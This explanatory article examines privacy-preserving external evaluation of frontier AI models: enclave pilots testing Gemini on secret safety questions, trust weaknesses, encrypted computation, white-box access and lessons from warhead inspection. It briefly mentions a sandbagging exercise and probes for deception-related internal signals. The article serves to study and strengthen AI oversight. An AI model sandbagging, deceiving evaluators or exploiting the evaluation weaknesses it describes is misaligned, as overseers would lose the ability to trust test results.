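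The rehearsal left the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) exposed to the institute and the test code exposed to Anthropic. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) concluded from the rehearsal and a social media project that AI companies could no longer use privacy and security as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That conclusion was premature, since nothing the rehearsal protected was secret. Beers and Toner's research centre was also one of OpenMined's early funders.

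The 2026 pilots did involve real secrets. In the first, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reserved questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces the AILuminate safety test. The questions were designed to get the model to help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, or to produce hate speech and material about self-harm. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

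Google risked little in these pilots, because its weights went to a machine in its own cloud and the model was a small one it already sold. The evaluators risked more, because a leak would have spoiled questions that no model had seen. Trask and colleagues report neither the scores nor the number of questions. Half of the paper's 30 authors list a Google affiliation, and the others come from OpenMined and the organisations that supplied the questions or ran the tests. The paper is good evidence that participants found the arrangement acceptable, but there is no outside account of whether it kept the weights and questions secret.

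Hiding the answers from Google also makes faults harder to report. If AVERI found a dangerous answer, it would have to describe the fault without revealing the question. Bucknall and colleagues recall a similar problem from an earlier audit of an Anthropic model. After reading the auditors' report, Anthropic said it could have helped them find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods.

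### Google's part in guarding the questions

Enclaves normally protect a customer from a dishonest cloud company. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data, and that most customers can consider this unlikely. In the pilots, however, the evaluators were hiding their questions from the developer that owned the cloud company.

The technical report discloses three further weaknesses. First, Gemini's code used Google's own private functions, and rewriting it to use only public ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code that handled its questions, and the agreed list of functions couldn't cover all of it, but AVERI knew this and went ahead.

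The second weakness was in the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can compile the code and get the same hash. An evaluator has to trust that the running system matches the published source.

Third, Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so Google could in principle, without Intel's help, have falsely vouched for a machine running different software. Nothing suggests that it did. The 2024 rehearsal was more independent in this respect, because Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave and neither was being tested or supplying the questions.

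In the pilots, the enclave should have kept the questions out of ordinary server logs, and so out of any training data copied from them. It offered much less protection against deliberate copying, because the evaluators had to trust Google's hidden code and Google's account of what was running. Isaac and colleagues' claim that the process verifies cryptographically that both sides' secrets stay private is therefore too strong for the pilots.

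Some of this is fairly easy to fix. The evaluator could check the chip manufacturer's signature itself and require the layers it can inspect to block all outgoing traffic except the encrypted results. Making Gemini's code inspectable would take longer.

The evaluator also has to trust whoever keeps the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that cloud companies must secure enclave hardware against physical attack. In 2025 several research groups published physical attacks that defeated protections on Intel's and AMD's enclave chips, and both companies replied that they don't claim to protect against attackers with physical access. Other kinds of attack may also be possible. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in their study of Intel's TDX, the technology used in the pilots, that the host still shares physical hardware with the protected software.

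Whoever hosts the enclave has physical access to the machine, which exposes the questions if the host is the developer and the weights if it is the evaluator. A company with no stake in the test would be a better host. It would still have to guard the building, but stealing the questions or weights would take it much more effort and expertise than if both sides had sent it their files unencrypted.

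### Five ways to divide the trust

Rajore and colleagues built a system that can run a private test in five ways. The first three rely on someone's honesty, the fourth on an enclave, and the fifth on encryption alone.

| Where the test runs | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | What the two sides rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer | Developer | The developer discards the questions and runs the right model |
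| Evaluator's machines | Evaluator | Evaluator | The evaluator guards the weights and reports the true score |
| A third party's machines | Third party | Third party | The third party is honest and secure |
| Enclave | Nobody, if it works | Nobody, if it works | The chip, the host and the approved software |
| Both sides' machines, with joint encryption | Evaluator only | Developer only | The encryption holds and both follow the procedure |

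AITE belongs in the third row when the data come from someone other than NIST. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a neutral intermediary, though they think this may be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control over how outsiders test their models.

The last row uses secure multi-party computation. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces and shares some of them with the other. For example, a developer could split a weight of 7 into 52 and −45. One piece alone reveals nothing about the weight if the developer chose it at random from a large enough range. The two computers calculate with the pieces and combine their results only at the end, so neither side sees the other's numbers.

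Joint encryption removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but it is slow. Rajore and colleagues timed Llama 2, an open-weight model with seven billion weights. Each question took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine, about 1% longer in an enclave, and 12.3 seconds with joint encryption. At those speeds, a test of 5,153 questions would take less than five minutes in an enclave and more than 17 hours with joint encryption. The two machines running the encrypted test would also have to exchange about 199 terabytes of data.

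The encrypted version requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which is another drawback for commercial developers. The fastest systems also depend on both sides running the agreed program faithfully. For now, an enclave is more practical for a large model, provided the two sides can agree on a host.

An enclave can also help with the Volkswagen problem. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a test in an enclave and publishing the signed result in a public registry. Users could then check that the model answering them is the one that passed. This would be useful even when the test questions aren't secret.

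### Looking at a model's internals

So far the pilots have hidden the questions but given the evaluator only the model's answers. The UK sandbagging game suggested that finding some faults requires deeper access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. To fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, the highest of which is white-box.

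White-box access is hard to reconcile with secret weights, because a model's internal signals can reveal the weights. Suppose one layer takes in a list of d numbers, x, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to produce another list, y. An evaluator who records both lists for d sufficiently different inputs can arrange them as the columns of two tables, X and Y, and calculate

W = YX<sup>−1</sup>

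If d is 8,000, about 8,000 tokens of text could be enough, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Rounding would make the result approximate, and the evaluator would have to repeat the calculation for every layer. But an enclave that released all the internal signals would effectively be releasing the model.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes that evaluators study the model through a standard interface that provides useful signals but not the weights. Separate controls would limit how much information could leave the enclave. The paper describes three ways to set up such a facility, each dividing trust differently. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and validated the evaluation interface.

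Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested part of this idea. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave together with vllm-lens, a program that copies out a model's internal signals. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the enclave slowed the model by 33% with vllm-lens and by about 7% without it. Their company sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used.

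Most of the extra delay arose because vllm-lens makes the processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time. Normally the processor records a long series of instructions once and then replays it with a single command, but vllm-lens can't copy signals during a replay, so it turns the recording off. In an enclave, the traffic between the two chips is encrypted, which adds a small delay to each instruction.

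The percentages leave out a larger slowdown, which comes from the tools used to look inside the model. In one set of timings, a job took 0.45 seconds without the enclave or the tools, 1.57 seconds with the tools alone, and 2.17 seconds with both. The tools more than tripled the time, and the enclave then added about another third. An evaluator could tolerate that for a few thousand questions, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that recording all but the layers under study would recover some of the speed.

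The Gemini pilot ran on one GPU, but the largest models need many, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of the model.

The safest output would be a yes-or-no answer to an agreed question, such as whether an internal signal associated with deception rose above a set level. Ten thousand such answers contain at most 10,000 bits, while the table W in the example above has 64 million weights. But the evaluator would have to choose its questions in advance and would lose much of the freedom to explore that helped auditors find unexpected faults.

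### Lessons from warhead inspection

Arms-control specialists call a device that gives only this kind of short answer an "information barrier". An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but a detector good enough to recognise weapons-grade plutonium can also reveal details of the warhead's design. So an electronic box compares the detector's reading with agreed limits and shows a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

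Building a box that both countries trust is much harder than making it show a light. The host country worries that the box will secretly record the reading, while the inspector worries that a hidden switch will turn the light green whatever is in the container. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspector take the box away to examine it. If the host has had the box to itself beforehand, the inspector has little reason to believe the light.

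One proposed solution is to build several identical boxes from simple parts and choose among them at random. Suppose the host builds ten. The inspector picks one for the measurement and takes four of the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged two of the ten, the chance that the inspector uses a rigged box and takes home only honest ones is

2/10 × 5/9 ≈ 11%

No other number of rigged boxes gives the host a better chance. The calculation assumes that the inspector will recognise a rigged box after taking it apart, so designers want the parts to be simple.

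Nobody can check a modern processor that thoroughly. Its lowest layers of software are closed, and Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust Intel or AMD for them, but they offer a partial substitute for random selection. The manufacturer supplies the same layers to every customer, so the company hosting an enclave can't prepare a special version for one victim. This protects the evaluator from a dishonest host but not from a fault that affects every chip of that type.

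*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes avoiding the problem with network taps that capture evidence of what ran on a company's hardware. But that evidence is confidential, so the two sides would still need an arrangement for checking it.

Evaluators could borrow two other practices from warhead inspection. Before a real measurement, an inspector can put an ordinary piece of metal in the container and check that the light turns red. Similarly, before sending any secret questions, an evaluator could change one line of the approved software and check that the attestation no longer matches. The evaluator could also choose the machine at random from a large group just before the test, leaving the host little time to tamper with it.

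Two governments can spend years agreeing on the design of a warhead barrier because it can make the same measurement for decades. AI evaluators change their tests far more often, and both sides have to review the new code each time. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing speed, are now the main obstacle. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. That would save time on the standard layers, but someone would still have to read each new test program before giving it access to the weights.
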